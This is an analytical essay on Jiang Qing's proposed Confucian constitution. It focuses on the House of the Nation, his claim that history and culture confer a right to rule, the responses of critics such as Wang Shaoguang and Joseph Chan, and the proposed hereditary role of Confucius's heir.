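# Jiang Qing's House of the Nation and the claim that history and culture make power legitimate

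## Who is Jiang Qing, and what is the House of the Nation for?

Jiang Qing (born 1953) is a Chinese Confucian thinker who wants to replace China's present political system with a constitution based on Confucian principles rather than with liberal democracy. He is not related to Mao Zedong's wife, whose name is spelled the same way in English. His plan centres on a parliament of three chambers, only one of them elected. Another, the House of the Nation (*Guoti Yuan*), would represent the country's history and culture. The direct heir of Confucius would lead it, and descendants of sages, rulers and heroes would hold many of its seats. Jiang wants this chamber because he believes that popular support alone cannot give a government the right to rule, and that a government must also be faithful to its country's past.

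The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, who co-edited the English edition of Jiang's work, calls the plan in his *Introduction* the most detailed systematic alternative to both the current regime and Western-style democracy. Bell's estimate of Jiang's influence is on the high side. In 2012, a scholar editing a journal issue on Jiang guessed on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way that about 80 percent of academics were against Jiang. The scholar thought Jiang's real following was outside the universities, among people trying to revive Confucian practices and institutions.

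### From Marx to Confucius

Jiang grew up in Guiyang, in the south-western province of Guizhou, the son of a high-ranking Communist official. During the Cultural Revolution he joined the army, repaired trucks, and read Marx's *Capital* in his spare time. In 1978 he won a place to study law in Chongqing, where he read Locke, Rousseau and the young Marx and tried to combine their ideas into a liberal Marxism. In his essay "Back to Marxism", posted on a campus notice board in 1980, he argued that Marxism was a theory of humanism rather than class struggle, and was compatible with individual rights and democracy. The authorities suppressed the essay, then failed his thesis, "A Critique of Stalinism", which made the same case. He wrote another thesis, on Confucius's humanism, to earn his degree.

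After politics went badly for him, he turned to religion. He spent four years on a mountain in Chongqing studying Buddhist scriptures, according to the columnist Xujun Eberlein (2010) in *China: Democracy, or Confucianism?*, and decided that Buddhism had an answer to life and death for the individual but little guidance for a nation. Christianity also attracted him, and he translated Christian books and tried several times to join a church, but found that "the spirit of Chinese culture drags my legs behind", as Bell quotes him. In effect, he rejected Christianity because it did not belong to his culture, and he would later reject liberal democracy for China for much the same reason. Meanwhile, in 1984, he had come across the works of Tang Junyi, a philosopher in Hong Kong, learned that Confucian scholarship had survived outside the mainland, and set out to revive it there.

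Jiang agreed with the democrats that the government had lost much of its legitimacy when it crushed the student movement in 1989, but not that China therefore needed Western-style democracy. He saw the bloodshed as one of a series of disasters, going back to the early twentieth century, caused by Chinese elites who imposed foreign ideologies, including Marxism and liberalism, on the people and told them to give up their own way of life. He suggested that Westerners would be just as disoriented if somebody tried to impose a Saudi-style Islamic regime on them. A few months after the protests ended, he published an article arguing that Confucianism should replace Marxism. Matthew Schmitz, in First Things' *Confucian Integralism*, treats the article as the manifesto of a new movement.

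The article also began Jiang's move away from the Confucians he had been learning from. Tang and his colleagues in Hong Kong and Taiwan taught a Confucianism of self-cultivation, and most of them expected it to fit within a liberal democracy. Jiang called this "mind Confucianism" and coined the name "political Confucianism" for what he thought it left out. Ruiping Fan (2011), in *The Renaissance of Confucianism in Contemporary China*, sets out Jiang's four complaints about the self-cultivation school: it dwells on the individual and discounts family and social ties; it is too absorbed in metaphysics to recognize political problems; it looks inward and neglects ritual and law; and it is detached from its historical circumstances.

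Jiang's disagreement with the philosopher Mou Zongsan helps explain his project. Confucians traditionally hope to move from "inner sageliness" to "outer kingliness", or from a well-ordered mind to a well-ordered state. Mou took the modern form of outer kingliness to be science and democracy. Since these belong to the intellect and Confucian insight is moral, he argued that moral reason must restrain itself to make room for intellectual reason. Jiang answered that a Confucianism that restrains itself to arrive at Western institutions is no longer Confucian. He thinks China should take its institutions from its own tradition, which for him means above all the *Gongyang Commentary*, an early commentary on the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the chronicle of the state of Lu traditionally attributed to Confucius. Jiang grants that Confucianism also needs self-cultivation. The Taiwanese scholar Li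 Minghui, one of his sharpest critics, denies that Confucianism and liberalism basically conflict. If Li is right, Jiang's project loses much of its motive.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Bell reports that Jiang uses "legitimacy" to mean whatever determines whether a ruler has the right to govern. This is the normative sense of the word. Social scientists more often use it in a sociological sense, in which a government is legitimate if the people living under it believe it has the right to rule. A government can be legitimate in either sense without being legitimate in the other, as when a usurper convinces people that he has the right to rule.

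The sociological sense matters because belief helps keep governments in power. Philip Huang (2014), in *中国政治体系正当性基础的来源与走向*, an essay on the sources of legitimacy in China's political system, recalls Max Weber's point that people will accept a government willingly and over a long period only if it has some legitimacy. The political scientist Wang Shaoguang (2010), in *"王道政治"是个好东西？* ("Is 'the politics of the Humane Authority' a good thing?"), used the sociological sense against Jiang, whose project starts from the claim that China lacks legitimacy. Wang argued that a philosopher's judgment does not create a crisis unless the people themselves doubt the system, and surveys suggest that they do not. In a ranking of 72 countries by the political scientist Bruce Gilley, China came second on citizens' attitudes to their government, scoring 8.5 against 7.12 for the United States.

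People have long questioned how far to trust such survey answers in a one-party state. Wang replies that the results held in later surveys that let people say "don't know" or decline to answer. That helps with respondents who would rather keep quiet, but less with those who think praise is the safe reply. Jiang responded by separating normative legitimacy from the masses' "subjective endorsement" of things as they are. He added that popular legitimacy includes not only satisfaction with living standards but also freedom of speech, religion and the press, and a sense of fairness. He thought the Chinese people were plainly discontented on those additional counts.

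Jiang does not always use "legitimate" in the normative sense. He wants a hereditary head of state partly because he thinks people will feel awe and loyalty towards such a person, and so regard the state as legitimate. That is a claim about what people will believe, and it requires different evidence from a claim about who has the right to rule.

### Three sources, three chambers

Jiang objects that democracy recognises only one source of legitimacy, the people. In his view, the separation of powers doesn't fix this, because it divides the exercise of power but leaves the people as the only source of its legitimacy. In modern Europe they have replaced God, who was the sole source in medieval times. If the people want something wicked, or want comfort now that will harm their grandchildren, no other part of the system has the standing to refuse. Jiang's alternative is the Way of the Humane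 Authority (*wangdao*), the old Confucian ideal of rule by a true king, in which power needs three kinds of legitimacy at once. He gives each kind its own chamber. The Han dynasty thinker Dong Zhongshu found the idea in the written character for "king", 王, whose three horizontal strokes stand for heaven, earth and the human, with a vertical stroke joining them.

The legitimacy of heaven comes from a sacred moral order and a ruling will above human beings. "Heaven" has several meanings in Chinese philosophy (the historian Feng Youlan counted five), and in later articles Jiang has explained this legitimacy more simply as "substantive morality". The House of Ru (*ru* means a Confucian scholar) would represent it. Scholars would nominate the candidates, who would then have to pass an examination on the Confucian classics and serve a trial period in lower levels of government. Bell expects its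 members to speak mainly for people who have no vote, such as future generations and foreigners, and for the natural environment.

Earth stands for history and culture. A government has the legitimacy of earth if it keeps to its own country's traditions, which for Jiang chiefly means the Confucian tradition in China's case. The House of the Nation would be responsible for this form of legitimacy. Its members would include professors of Chinese history, retired officials and representatives of the main religions, as well as the descendants.

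The legitimacy of the human is the will of the people, which determines whether they will obey. The House of the People, the only one of the three chambers that a Western parliamentarian would find familiar, would represent that will. Its members would be elected by universal suffrage and by functional constituencies such as occupational groups.

The three kinds of legitimacy are supposed to balance, but Jiang ranks heaven above both earth and the human because he holds, citing the *Book of Changes*, that all things come from the one principle of heaven. Wang points out that Jiang's 2003 book listed popular legitimacy first, and that he moved heaven to the top only in later writings.

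The ranking affects how bills become law. A bill needs the approval of at least two chambers, and the House of Ru has a veto. (Fan describes a stricter rule, under which important decisions need all three chambers.) Under the two-chamber rule, the scholars can make law with the help of either of the other chambers, but those two cannot make law against the scholars' veto. The House of the Nation would therefore cast the deciding vote when the scholars wanted a bill and the elected chamber did not. Jiang gives the example of a bill to restrict religious freedom, which the People and the Nation would vote down if the scholars proposed it. On Wang's account, the chief executive and the chief judicial officer need the consent of all three chambers, so the House of the Nation could block those appointments alone.

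Jiang's design also includes an Academy of Confucian scholars, which would supervise the state, set its examinations and could recall leaders for dereliction of duty. A symbolic monarch would represent the continuity of the state across generations and head the House of the Nation.

### How the plan reached print, and how far off it is

Jiang made his name with *Political Confucianism*, which came out in Taiwan in January 2003 and on the mainland that May, according to *由「內聖」向「外王」的轉折*, Li Minghui's (2003) review essay on the turn from inner sageliness to outer kingliness. A sequel with more on the constitution appeared in Taiwan. As of 2012 no mainland publisher had brought it out, but copies circulated online. In May 2010 Bell and Fan held a workshop on Jiang's proposals at the City University of Hong Kong, because official permission or funding would have been hard to get on the mainland.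 The workshop papers became Jiang's *A Confucian Constitutional Order*, which Princeton University Press published in October 2012.

Four of Jiang's critics have their own chapters in that book. Joseph Chan objects that a state that promotes Confucianism as a complete doctrine will set citizens of different beliefs against one another, and he would rather it promote particular Confucian values piecemeal. Bai Tongdong thinks Jiang took his idea of heaven from the wrong Confucians, those of the Han dynasty, who in Bai's view used it to win power for themselves. Li Chenyang suspects that the metaphysics is there to justify the Academy. Wang, the only socialist of the four, thinks Western democracy suffers from too little democracy rather than too much. Jiang replied to all four at length, and Bell remarks with some unease that he made no concessions.

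No country has adopted the plan. Jiang calls it "a high-flying political ideal" and names three conditions that would have to be met first. Confucianism must revive throughout Chinese society, a large body of scholars inside and outside government must form of its own accord around a shared Confucian faith and a will to act on it, and China must write the way of Confucius and Mencius into its constitution. He thinks all this is possible in the long run. When Eberlein asked about Confucianism's prospects of becoming the state ideology, Jiang said that he was not optimistic and that it might take several decades.

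Wang thinks even that is optimistic. He compared search traffic on Baidu, China's main search engine, and found that from 2006 users looked up "Mao Zedong Thought" far more often than "Confucian thought", and "Confucian thought" much more often than "liberalism". Search traffic is a weak measure of allegiance, not least because Mao Zedong Thought is a compulsory subject at Chinese universities. But the result fits Wang's broader point that renewed interest in Confucius is a long way from a Confucian state. Bell doubts that China will adopt even a modified version of the plan without more freedom of political speech, a condition missing from Jiang's list.

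## Why should history and culture give anyone a right to rule?

As Wang summarises the Chinese texts, Jiang's legitimacy of earth requires every country's political order to follow that country's own *wentong* (文统, its line of culture) and *daotong* (道统, the line by which its moral teaching, or Way, has been handed down). Jiang says that foreign doctrines, whether liberal or socialist, have usurped (*jianyue*, 僭越) the place of Confucianism in China. On this view, a government could be honest, competent and popular and still be a usurper.

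The rule applies to every country. Jiang allows that liberal democracy may suit the West, given its history, yet he recommends the Way of the Humane Authority to Western countries too. He can hold both views if every country needs all three kinds of legitimacy but draws the legitimacy of earth from its own past. Even then, his position is awkward, because government by popular consent is by now a fairly old Western tradition, and he would have Western countries stop treating consent as the only source of legitimacy.

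### Where the idea comes from

The term *wangdao* is older than the theory. Zhou period writers used it for the idealised rulers of the first three dynasties. Its classic source is a passage about impartiality in the *Book of Documents*: "Without selfish likings, pursue the royal way", in the translation given by Writing History with China's *Historiographical Concepts*. The passage does not mention three sources of legitimacy, which Jiang gets from Han dynasty scholars. They liked to explain a word by taking its written character apart.

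Han scholars explained the character 王 (*wang*, "king") in two ways. Dong Zhongshu explained it by its shape, three joined strokes, and Jiang builds on this explanation. Others explained it by its sound, which resembles *wang* (往), "to go towards". The *Baihu tong*, a Han compendium, therefore defined a king as the person to whom all under heaven turn. The explanation from sound suits Jiang's critic Wang better, because it makes a king of whoever the people go over to.

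Even the structure of Dong's triad of heaven, earth and humanity gives Jiang less support than he needs, because Dong's "earth" means the ground, the partner of heaven, and not history or culture. Elsewhere in the *Chunqiu fanlu*, the collection attributed to Dong, earth feeds and clothes people, while ritual and music, the closest things there to culture, belong to the human part of the triad.

Jiang connects earth to history through a second idea, *da yitong* (大一统), usually translated as "great unification". The phrase comes from the opening of the *Gongyang Commentary*. The chronicle it comments on begins with "the king's first month", and the commentator explains that this wording honours unity, meaning that everyone keeps one king's calendar. But *tong* can also mean a line of succession, as in *daotong*, and Jiang takes the doctrine to require each country to keep to its own line.

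This reading departs from the *Gongyang* scholars, who had in mind one king for all under heaven, not many nations each with its own tradition. Sun Lei (2024), in *"Great Unification" and the Construction of Political Legitimacy Theory Centered on Chinese Civilization*, treats "all under heaven" as the highest claim to legitimacy in the Chinese political tradition. Yao Zhongqiu (2012) argues in *論憲法之中國性* ("On the Chineseness of the constitution") that China's constitution must guard the Confucian Way, and he says that the Chinese way of governing was universalist from the start. The principle that every nation should follow its own culture may be a good one, but it is largely Jiang's own, so he cannot claim the authority of the classics for it.

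Dong gives Jiang better support in a passage on new dynasties that Yao quotes. Dong wrote that a new king must move his residence, take a new title, and change the calendar and the colour of court dress to show that he follows heaven's will. Human relations, government, moral teaching and customs stay as they were, and the king changes institutions in name but never the Way in substance. Dong's king has heaven's backing but is still bound by what he inherits, which is close to what Jiang means by the legitimacy of earth.

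Dong also summed up the way of the *Annals* as "serve heaven and model on antiquity" (奉天而法古). His school believed that Confucius had written the chronicle as a guide for a later sage and had the Han dynasty in mind. According to *汉道、王道、天道* ("The Way of the Han, the Way of the king, the Way of heaven"), a study of Dong's thought, his theory was practical politics, advising the Han to rule by moral instruction rather than punishment. Dong drew his historical argument from antiquity and his theological one from heaven. Jiang uses the same two authorities for a different purpose, to decide who has the right to rule.

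### The argument in five steps

The classics will persuade only people who already accept their authority, so Jiang also needs reasons that an outsider can weigh. In *A Confucian Constitution in China*, an op-ed listed on ChinaFile, he and Bell say there is no compelling reason for a government to have only one source of legitimacy. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether history and culture are sources of legitimacy.

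A fuller argument combines Jiang's case for a hereditary head of state, which is about generations, with his reading of *da yitong*, which is about culture. Jiang defends the two separately.

1. A state outlasts the people who live in it at any one time.
2. It therefore belongs to the dead and the unborn as well as to the living, who have a duty to maintain it and hand it on.
3. The living therefore may not dispose of it alone, and their consent is not enough to make a government legitimate.
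4. What the generations share is the country's own culture, so a political order keeps faith with all of them only by following that culture.
5. An order cut off from the culture therefore lacks a right to rule, even if the living consent to it.

The opening claim, which Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations also depends on, is true in an ordinary sense, since treaties and public debts bind people who had no part in making them. But Jiang means more than this. Bell reports that he thinks of the state as a mysterious body from a distant past, and Yao similarly describes a spiritual community whose members share values and memories across generations. If "the state" means the legal body, China's present state dates from 1949 and its inheritance includes Mao. If it means the civilisation, it is old enough to include Confucius, but no government holds a civilisation and no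 voters could give it away. Jiang needs the second meaning to include Confucius and the first to draw a conclusion about who may govern.

### Obligation or attachment?

People do not usually have to keep what they inherit. A woman who inherits her parents' shop can sell it even if she is fond of it. She could not sell it if she held it in trust for her children, so Jiang needs the state to be a trust rather than a gift. But somebody has to set up a trust, on terms that the trustees can know, and past generations of Chinese agreed on no such terms. They changed what they inherited, sometimes by force. The Qin conquered six rival states and governed them through commanderies and counties. Later dynasties kept this system, and Yao now counts it as a solid Chinese tradition and a reason for China not to become a federation.

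Jiang's better answer is filial piety. For a Confucian, what children owe their parents does not rest on a contract, and Jiang extends this attitude to "running the state with piety" and sacrificing to the sages with piety. This explains well enough why a Confucian would feel obliged to the dead, but it gives no reason to someone who doubts that filial duty extends to the state. Even someone who is grateful to their ancestors seems to owe them honour rather than a life under their institutions.

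Some of Jiang's arguments concern only people's attachment to the state. He argues, for example, that people need a symbolic monarch on whom to project their sense of belonging. That may be true, and anyone drafting a constitution should consider it, but people can feel that they belong to a state that has no right to rule them.

The unborn have a stronger claim than the dead, because the living can still harm them. Jiang gives the example of climate change, arguing that if China emitted as much carbon per head as the United States, the damage to the world would be irreparable. That example shows that future people need a habitable planet, but it doesn't follow that they need Confucian institutions, and nobody can ask them. A more modest argument for keeping a tradition alive on their behalf is that a dead tradition is hard to revive, so carelessness now would take a choice away from them.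 That would justify schools and archives, and perhaps a power to delay hasty laws, but it falls well short of justifying a share in sovereignty.

### From shared ownership to a Confucian state

Even if the living hold the state jointly with the dead and the unborn, only the living can act. Some living person has to decide what the others would want, and has to choose among the many opinions the dead left behind. Jiang is also not alone in thinking that a present majority should not decide everything. Democracies entrench rights, let courts strike down laws, and make their constitutions hard to amend. Many democrats would therefore agree with Jiang that present consent is necessary but not enough. They disagree with him about what else a government needs.

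His answer, fidelity to the country's culture, works only if the culture has definite political implications. But Chinese thinkers who value that culture as highly as he does have drawn quite different constitutions from it. Tang Junyi, whose books inspired Jiang to revive Confucian scholarship on the mainland, signed a manifesto in 1958 arguing that the moral development of Chinese culture requires constitutional democracy. Li Chenyang wants "Confucian content with democratic form", and points to Christianity, which adopted democratic forms in the West without giving up its beliefs. Yao admires the 1946 constitution of the Republic of China, which gave examinations and the supervision of officials their own branches of government. Wang keeps Jiang's three legitimacies but changes their content: socialism for heaven, democracy for the human, and for earth a Chinese civilisation of many peoples,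 much wider than Confucianism. Dongxian Jiang, a political theorist, attributes the authoritarian use of the tradition to one school, a growing number of "traditionalist Confucians" on the mainland.

The Communist Party can claim the inheritance too. Yao quotes a 2011 communiqué in which the party calls itself a faithful inheritor of China's fine traditional culture since its founding. Yang Guangbin (2026), a political scientist at Renmin University, argued in *为什么说历史政治学是一场范式革命* ("Why historical political science is a paradigm revolution") that because China's history is a history of the state, it was bound to produce corresponding political institutions. He presents his approach as an alternative standard for discussing China's political legitimacy. Yang defends the present system by appealing to history, which Jiang uses to argue that the system lacks legitimacy.

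It is also unclear when a foreign import becomes native. Buddhism came from India, yet Jiang would give Buddhists seats in the House of the Nation, along with Muslims and Christians. Marxism has been in China for about a hundred years. Jiang has a partial answer, which is that Marxism replaced Confucianism as the official teaching, while Buddhism flourished in China without doing so. But then his complaint against Marxism is that it pushed Confucianism out, and its foreign origin matters little.

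Jiang's conclusion is the hardest part of his argument to accept. He would have to say that a liberal government had no right to rule even if a large majority of the Chinese had freely voted for its constitution. Yao reaches a similar position on practical grounds. He argues that a constitution that departs from the Way cannot last, and gives the example of the Qin, which fell after fifteen years. But he also says that the Qin's system of local government outlasted the dynasty by two thousand years. Japan's constitution, which American occupiers drafted, has been in force since 1947, although Jiang might count it in his favour that it kept the emperor as a symbol of the state. And a government that will not last may still have the right to rule while it is in power.

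Jiang's voting rules do not quite match his theory either. He says that political power must have all three kinds of legitimacy, but a bill could become law over the objections of the House of the Nation if the other two chambers agreed. He could reply that only the constitution as a whole, not each law, needs the legitimacy of earth. But then that need would be largely met once the constitution was in place, and the chamber would require some further justification.

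### What about unjust inheritances?

Every country's past contains practices that nobody should want to continue. Americans inherited slavery, and Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. If fidelity to the past helps give rulers their right to rule, a government that abolishes such a custom seems to lose some of that right.

Jiang has two ways to avoid justifying customs such as foot-binding. He uses "culture" to mean the Confucian tradition rather than every old custom, and the Confucian classics do not tell anyone to bind feet. He also ranks heaven above earth, so a sacred morality can overrule history. First Things describes his Academy as a body whose loyalty to unchanging truths would keep China from genocide, unjust war and the destruction of the countryside.

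This would partly work in the legislature. The House of Ru and the House of the People could together abolish an unjust practice that the House of the Nation wanted to keep. (Under the stricter rule that Fan describes, they could not do so if the decision counted as important.) But if the scholars in the House of Ru favoured the practice, they could veto its abolition even if both other chambers supported it, so Heaven would remove only the injustices that Confucian scholars recognise.

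The scholars learn what heaven requires from the Confucian classics, which are also at the centre of the legitimacy of earth. They can use the classics to condemn footbinding, but they are poorly placed to condemn anything the classics endorse. Mencius held that those who work with their minds govern, while those who work with their strength are governed and provide the food, and he called this a principle that the whole world accepts. Wang regards it as the sort of inequality that China's revolution was right to attack, and says that Jiang accepts it entirely. Same-sex marriage raises a similar difficulty. First Things cites it as an issue on which the House of Ru could block a bill that both other chambers supported, although Jiang would have the state leave same-sex couples alone. People who think it unjust to exclude these couples from marriage would have to persuade the scholars.

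Confucians can show piety towards what they inherit and still criticise it. Jiang himself cites Confucius's remark that when a father is unjust, his son contends with him. His Academy would keep a record of what leaders say and do, and would revive posthumous titles, through which the living judged dead rulers. But a son who contends with his father needs a standard that does not depend on the father's word. Jiang thinks heaven provides one, and says faith in it must rest on "a mystical intuition that transcends reason". Appealing to intuition would not help two people whose intuitions differed.

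Wang also doubts that learning makes people good judges of heaven's will. His example is Wang Yitang, a celebrated classical scholar who became a leading collaborator in Japanese-occupied north China. Wang Yitang ran an academy of national learning while assisting in campaigns that killed Chinese resisters. His record shows that a person can know the classics thoroughly and behave appallingly, though it is little evidence about Confucians in general, since every creed has had collaborators. Jiang's trial period in lower office might catch some such people, but an examination would not.

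### Chan's objection from pluralism

Joseph Chan, a political theorist at the University of Hong Kong, is more concerned with the variety of beliefs in China now, where free and equal citizens follow different religions and ways of life. Jiang's state would rank the goods of human life in a Confucian order and prescribe how to pursue them, a position Chan calls "extreme perfectionism". He expects it to damage civility, by which he means the willingness to keep an open mind, look for common ground and offer reasons that others can share. In such a varied society, it is also unclear whose culture a government should follow if it is told to follow the country's own.

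Filial piety is Chan's example of a value that the state could promote separately, without the metaphysics. A government might encourage a form that respects grown children's autonomy, instead of the traditional form that called for obedience to parents' wishes. Citizens would need a high degree of free speech to judge each value on its merits.

Jiang accepts that his doctrine is comprehensive and replies that Chan's is too. He argues that every stable society publicly affirms some philosophy, and that a society without one would fall into "moral anarchy". Chan's doctrine follows the American philosopher John Rawls and uses equal citizenship and personal autonomy to decide which parts of Confucianism are acceptable. Jiang says the United States gives priority to Protestant values and could not adopt Islamic, Hindu or Confucian ones as its constitutional principles. He suspects that Westerners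 recommend adopting Confucian values piecemeal so that liberal democracy can remain the framework for everything else.

Jiang adds that a society can make its leading values the official teaching without persecuting anyone, while other beliefs flourish in private. Under official Confucianism, state universities might put up statues only of Confucius, while Buddhists, Daoists and Christians put up their own in their temples and churches. He credits this arrangement with sparing China the religious wars of the West. But in 845 the Tang emperor Wuzong closed thousands of Buddhist monasteries, and the Taiping war of 1850–64, whose leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, killed many millions of people.

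Jiang is right that no state is completely neutral, and Chan's choice of acceptable values does reflect liberal priorities. But leading values can demand more or less of people who do not share them. The US Constitution forbids religious tests for office, so a Hindu can hold any office for which she is otherwise eligible without affirming Protestant doctrine. Jiang, by contrast, would reserve a chamber with a veto for scholars of one tradition. The American example also does not show that a country's leading values give its government the right to rule, since the slave states of the American South had leading values too.

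Bell raises the difficulty that Chinese culture has been eclectic about religion for much of its history. Many temples mix Daoist, Buddhist, Confucian and folk elements almost at random. If that eclecticism is part of the inheritance, then pluralism is a tradition as well as a modern condition that Jiang's state would have to manage, and fidelity to the past would be a reason to give people outside Confucianism more power than Jiang does.

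### Wang's surveys and Jiang's reply

Wang judges legitimacy by whether all under heaven turn to the ruler, a test that Han scholars drew from the sound of the word "king". He also points out that by Jiang's own standard China has lacked legitimacy for at least two thousand years, since Jiang admits that no dynasty after the first three fully achieved the Way of the Humane Authority.

Wang cites the surveys as evidence that the people do not share Jiang's doubts. Gilley ranked China second out of 72 countries on attitudes and thirteenth on behaviour, which he judged by voter turnout, violence in protests, and the share of central revenue from taxes on income, capital gains and property. Wang thinks the tax measure is unfair to China, which had no property tax at the time and divided its income tax between central and local government. In a comparison of confidence in government across 90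 countries, Vietnam and China ranked at the top, while the United States came 58th, Britain 68th, France 77th and Germany 87th.

Wang also cites polls to dispute Jiang's belief that Western governments at least have popular support. In 2005 an average of 37 percent of respondents across 29 European countries trusted their elected representatives, and trust in the police was on average 25.9 percentage points higher. In an American poll of April 2010, 24 percent viewed what Congress was doing positively and 65 percent negatively. Wang concludes that Western systems have too little popular legitimacy and blames the influence of the rich.

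These numbers do not quite measure legitimacy as Wang defines it, which is people's belief that the system is the right one for their country. A voter who has no confidence in the government may believe firmly in the system that lets her remove it. More than 70 percent of people in Western countries tend to say they are satisfied with how democracy works, but Wang sets that result aside because "democracy" might mean the current government, the system or the ideal. The word "government" is ambiguous in much the same way.

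Jiang replies that the masses' endorsement of things as they are is not normative legitimacy, which means no survey can settle whether a state has the legitimacy of earth. If the state also belongs to the dead and the unborn, even unanimous approval is only the approval of the living. But Jiang also says that the Chinese people are discontented about rights and fairness, and that claim does need the kind of evidence Wang presented.

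The surveys are also relevant to Jiang's belief that a lasting constitutional order must draw on a people's own culture to win legitimacy. By his account, the Chinese had lived under a foreign ideology since 1949, yet by 2010 they were reporting more confidence in their government than almost anyone else in the world. Fear may have inflated the figures. If they are even roughly right, either most people did not much mind that the ideology was foreign, or after sixty years they had come to see it as their own.

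## Who would sit in the House of the Nation, and who would choose them?

If the past is to have votes in a parliament, living people have to cast them. Jiang lists fourteen kinds of people who could do so in the House of the Nation, and lets the heir of Confucius choose among them. The list is nearly the same in Bell's introduction to the 2012 book and in the unpublished drafts that Wang summarised two years earlier. Members would qualify in one of three ways:

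- by descent: descendants of sages, of monarchs, of famous figures in history and culture, and of people who died out of loyalty to the state;
- by office or learning: university professors of Chinese history, retired senior officials, judges and diplomats, and respected members of society;
- by religion: representatives of Daoism, Buddhism, Islam, Tibetan Buddhism and Christianity.

Only four of the fourteen kinds of member are chosen by descent, though descent also decides who leads the house. Jiang argues for a hereditary monarch on the grounds that inheritance expresses the continuity of a state in a way that election cannot, and he presumably seats descendants for the same reason. Bell says the religious seats are there because the house is supposed to represent other traditions that have influenced China, as well as the Confucian one. The retired judges and diplomats are harder to connect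 with culture, because they know how the state works, but a career in the foreign ministry doesn't make someone an authority on China's heritage.

The Chinese wording that Wang reports is narrower in places than the English. Where the English has "rulers", the Chinese has "monarchs" (*junzhu*, 君主), so Mao's grandchildren would not qualify under that heading. The "patriots" of the English version are *zhonglie* (忠烈), people who died for their loyalty. That category would cause arguments, because people who died fighting the Qing for the Ming dynasty were martyrs to the Ming but rebels to the Qing. The word for Christianity (*jidujiao*, 基督教) can mean the whole religion or only its Protestant branch, so the position of Catholics is unclear. The list also omits the popular religion of China's mixed temples, which probably plays a part in more people's lives than some of the five faiths it names.

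### Longer and shorter versions

Jiang's proposal reached most English readers in a shorter form. Warp, Weft, and Way quotes a passage from the 2012 newspaper op-ed in which the members are descendants of great sages and rulers and representatives of the major religions. The passage omits the professors, retired officials, respected citizens, and descendants of cultural figures and martyrs in Jiang's fuller list, and it doesn't specify who would select the members. First Things gives another short list, of nobles, descendants of heroes, and religious minorities, although Jiang's list doesn't require anyone to hold a title.

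The contributor who posted the op-ed passage on Warp, Weft, and Way was baffled that Jiang would represent history and culture by literal lineage instead of by intellectual or religious heritage. The complaint fits the op-ed, except for its religious seats, but the longer list also allows for people who have spent their lives studying Chinese history. Jiang probably shortened the list for the newspaper rather than changing his mind, since the book with the longer version came out later that year.

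A more important difference is how much power the heir would have to appoint members. In Wang's summary the heir "designates" (*zhiding*, 指定) them. Bell first writes that the heir would select them, and later that the heir would have the power to approve or reject all proposals for deputies. An heir who designates members can fill the house with friends, while one who can only approve or reject proposals depends on others to make them. Those others might be a university or a Buddhist association, but neither summary specifies who they would be.

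On either reading, nobody could sit in the house against the heir's wishes. No individual has comparable power over the other two chambers. The heir would also control the balance among the fourteen kinds of member, unless the constitution fixed it. Jiang's list would allow one heir to appoint mostly historians and the next to appoint mostly descendants of emperors.

### The symbolic monarch

In Jiang's plan, the heir of Confucius has a second role as head of state. Jiang rules out an elected president because only the present generation would have chosen him. He also does not want to bring back the emperors. The old monarch, he says, represented both the state and the government, and people confused the two. He would separate them so that citizens could be loyal to a head of state who does not govern, and judge the government more coolly.

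The monarch would sign treaties, proclaim laws, appoint civil and military officials, grant amnesties and pardons, and award honours. Bell adds that the monarch could mediate between quarrelling power holders and speak out on matters that affect future generations, such as environmental damage. Most of these roles are similar to those of the Dutch and Japanese monarchs.

The monarch would also head the House of the Nation, and the chamber's Chinese name, *Guoti*, suggests why. The word means the form or body of a state, and Wang's outline of Jiang's constitution also uses it to classify the symbolic monarchy. First Things describes a second set of three institutions above the three chambers, in which the legislature as a whole represents the people, the monarch represents historical continuity, and the Academy represents heaven. The heir of Confucius would therefore represent China's history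 both as head of state and as head of a chamber.

Such a monarch would probably not be only symbolic. Jiang says that the legislature would have real power, the Academy would supervise, and the monarch would have symbolic power. But this monarch would decide who sits in one of the three chambers, and could therefore influence which bills pass and who becomes chief executive. The British king also appoints members of the House of Lords, but by convention he acts on the prime minister's advice. Neither Bell nor Wang mentions anyone whose advice Jiang's monarch would have to take.

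The monarch's job as mediator raises a related problem. If the House of the Nation blocked the elected chamber's choice of chief executive, the monarch, as heir of Confucius, would have to mediate between that chamber and a house that he led and had chosen himself. Jiang does provide another route, because the Academy can issue final verdicts in serious conflicts among state bodies. Its Confucian scholars would therefore decide the hardest cases instead of the monarch.

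### Five conditions and one candidate

Jiang does not simply assert that the monarch should come from Confucius's family. He sets out five conditions that a candidate must meet in today's China:

1. The candidate's bloodline is noble and ancient.
2. The line is political in nature.
3. There is clear proof that the line is direct and unbroken.
4. The line is unique enough to rule out competition from any other.
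5. The citizens universally respect and accept the person.

According to Bell, Jiang finds that the descendants of past emperors cannot meet the conditions and that only the direct heir of Confucius can. An emperor's heir would have no difficulty with nobility or politics, but he would have competitors, because China has had many ruling houses and nothing in the conditions ranks an heir of the Ming above an heir of the Tang or the Qing. An unbroken line would also be hard to prove, since a family that had lost the throne had good reason to hide its identity from the new dynasty. And many citizens would not respect the heir of a dynasty they regarded as a conqueror or a failure.

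Confucius's family is older and better documented, and its current head belongs to the 79th generation. Its claim to uniqueness is also fairly strong, although rival courts recognised different dukes for part of the Song period.

The requirement that the lineage be political is harder to meet, because Confucius held office but never ruled. Jiang's own school has an answer, since the *Gongyang* scholars of the Han called Confucius an "uncrowned king" whose teaching laid down how a state should be run. But if such teaching makes a lineage political, the descendants of Mencius have one too, and the heir of Confucius is no longer quite unique. Jiang would have to say that Confucius was different in kind from all other teachers. Confucians have generally believed this, but it is a judgment about his ideas that cannot be proved from his genealogy.

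Universal respect is a different kind of condition, because it depends on what living people think. Jiang argues for a hereditary monarch because he thinks the present generation should not choose the head of state by itself, yet this condition lets it reject the candidate. Neither summary describes a vote or any other way to find out whether the citizens accept the heir. Taken literally, the condition would rule everyone out, since no one is respected by everybody in a large country. On a looser reading, Confucius himself might meet it in China today, but people who respect Confucius might not also respect a descendant 79 generations later whom most people could not name.

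That man is Kung Tsui-chang, or Kong Chuichang in mainland spelling. *life as the heir to Confucius*, a profile shared on the MCLC mailing list on Chinese literature and culture, describes him as a 39-year-old businessman in Taiwan. When his grandfather died in 2008, Kung inherited the office of Sacrificial Official to Confucius, which the Republic of China created in 1935 to replace the title of Duke Yansheng. The dukes had special powers over the family's domain at Qufu, in Shandong province. Kung's official duties are to preside over yearly ceremonies in Taiwan.

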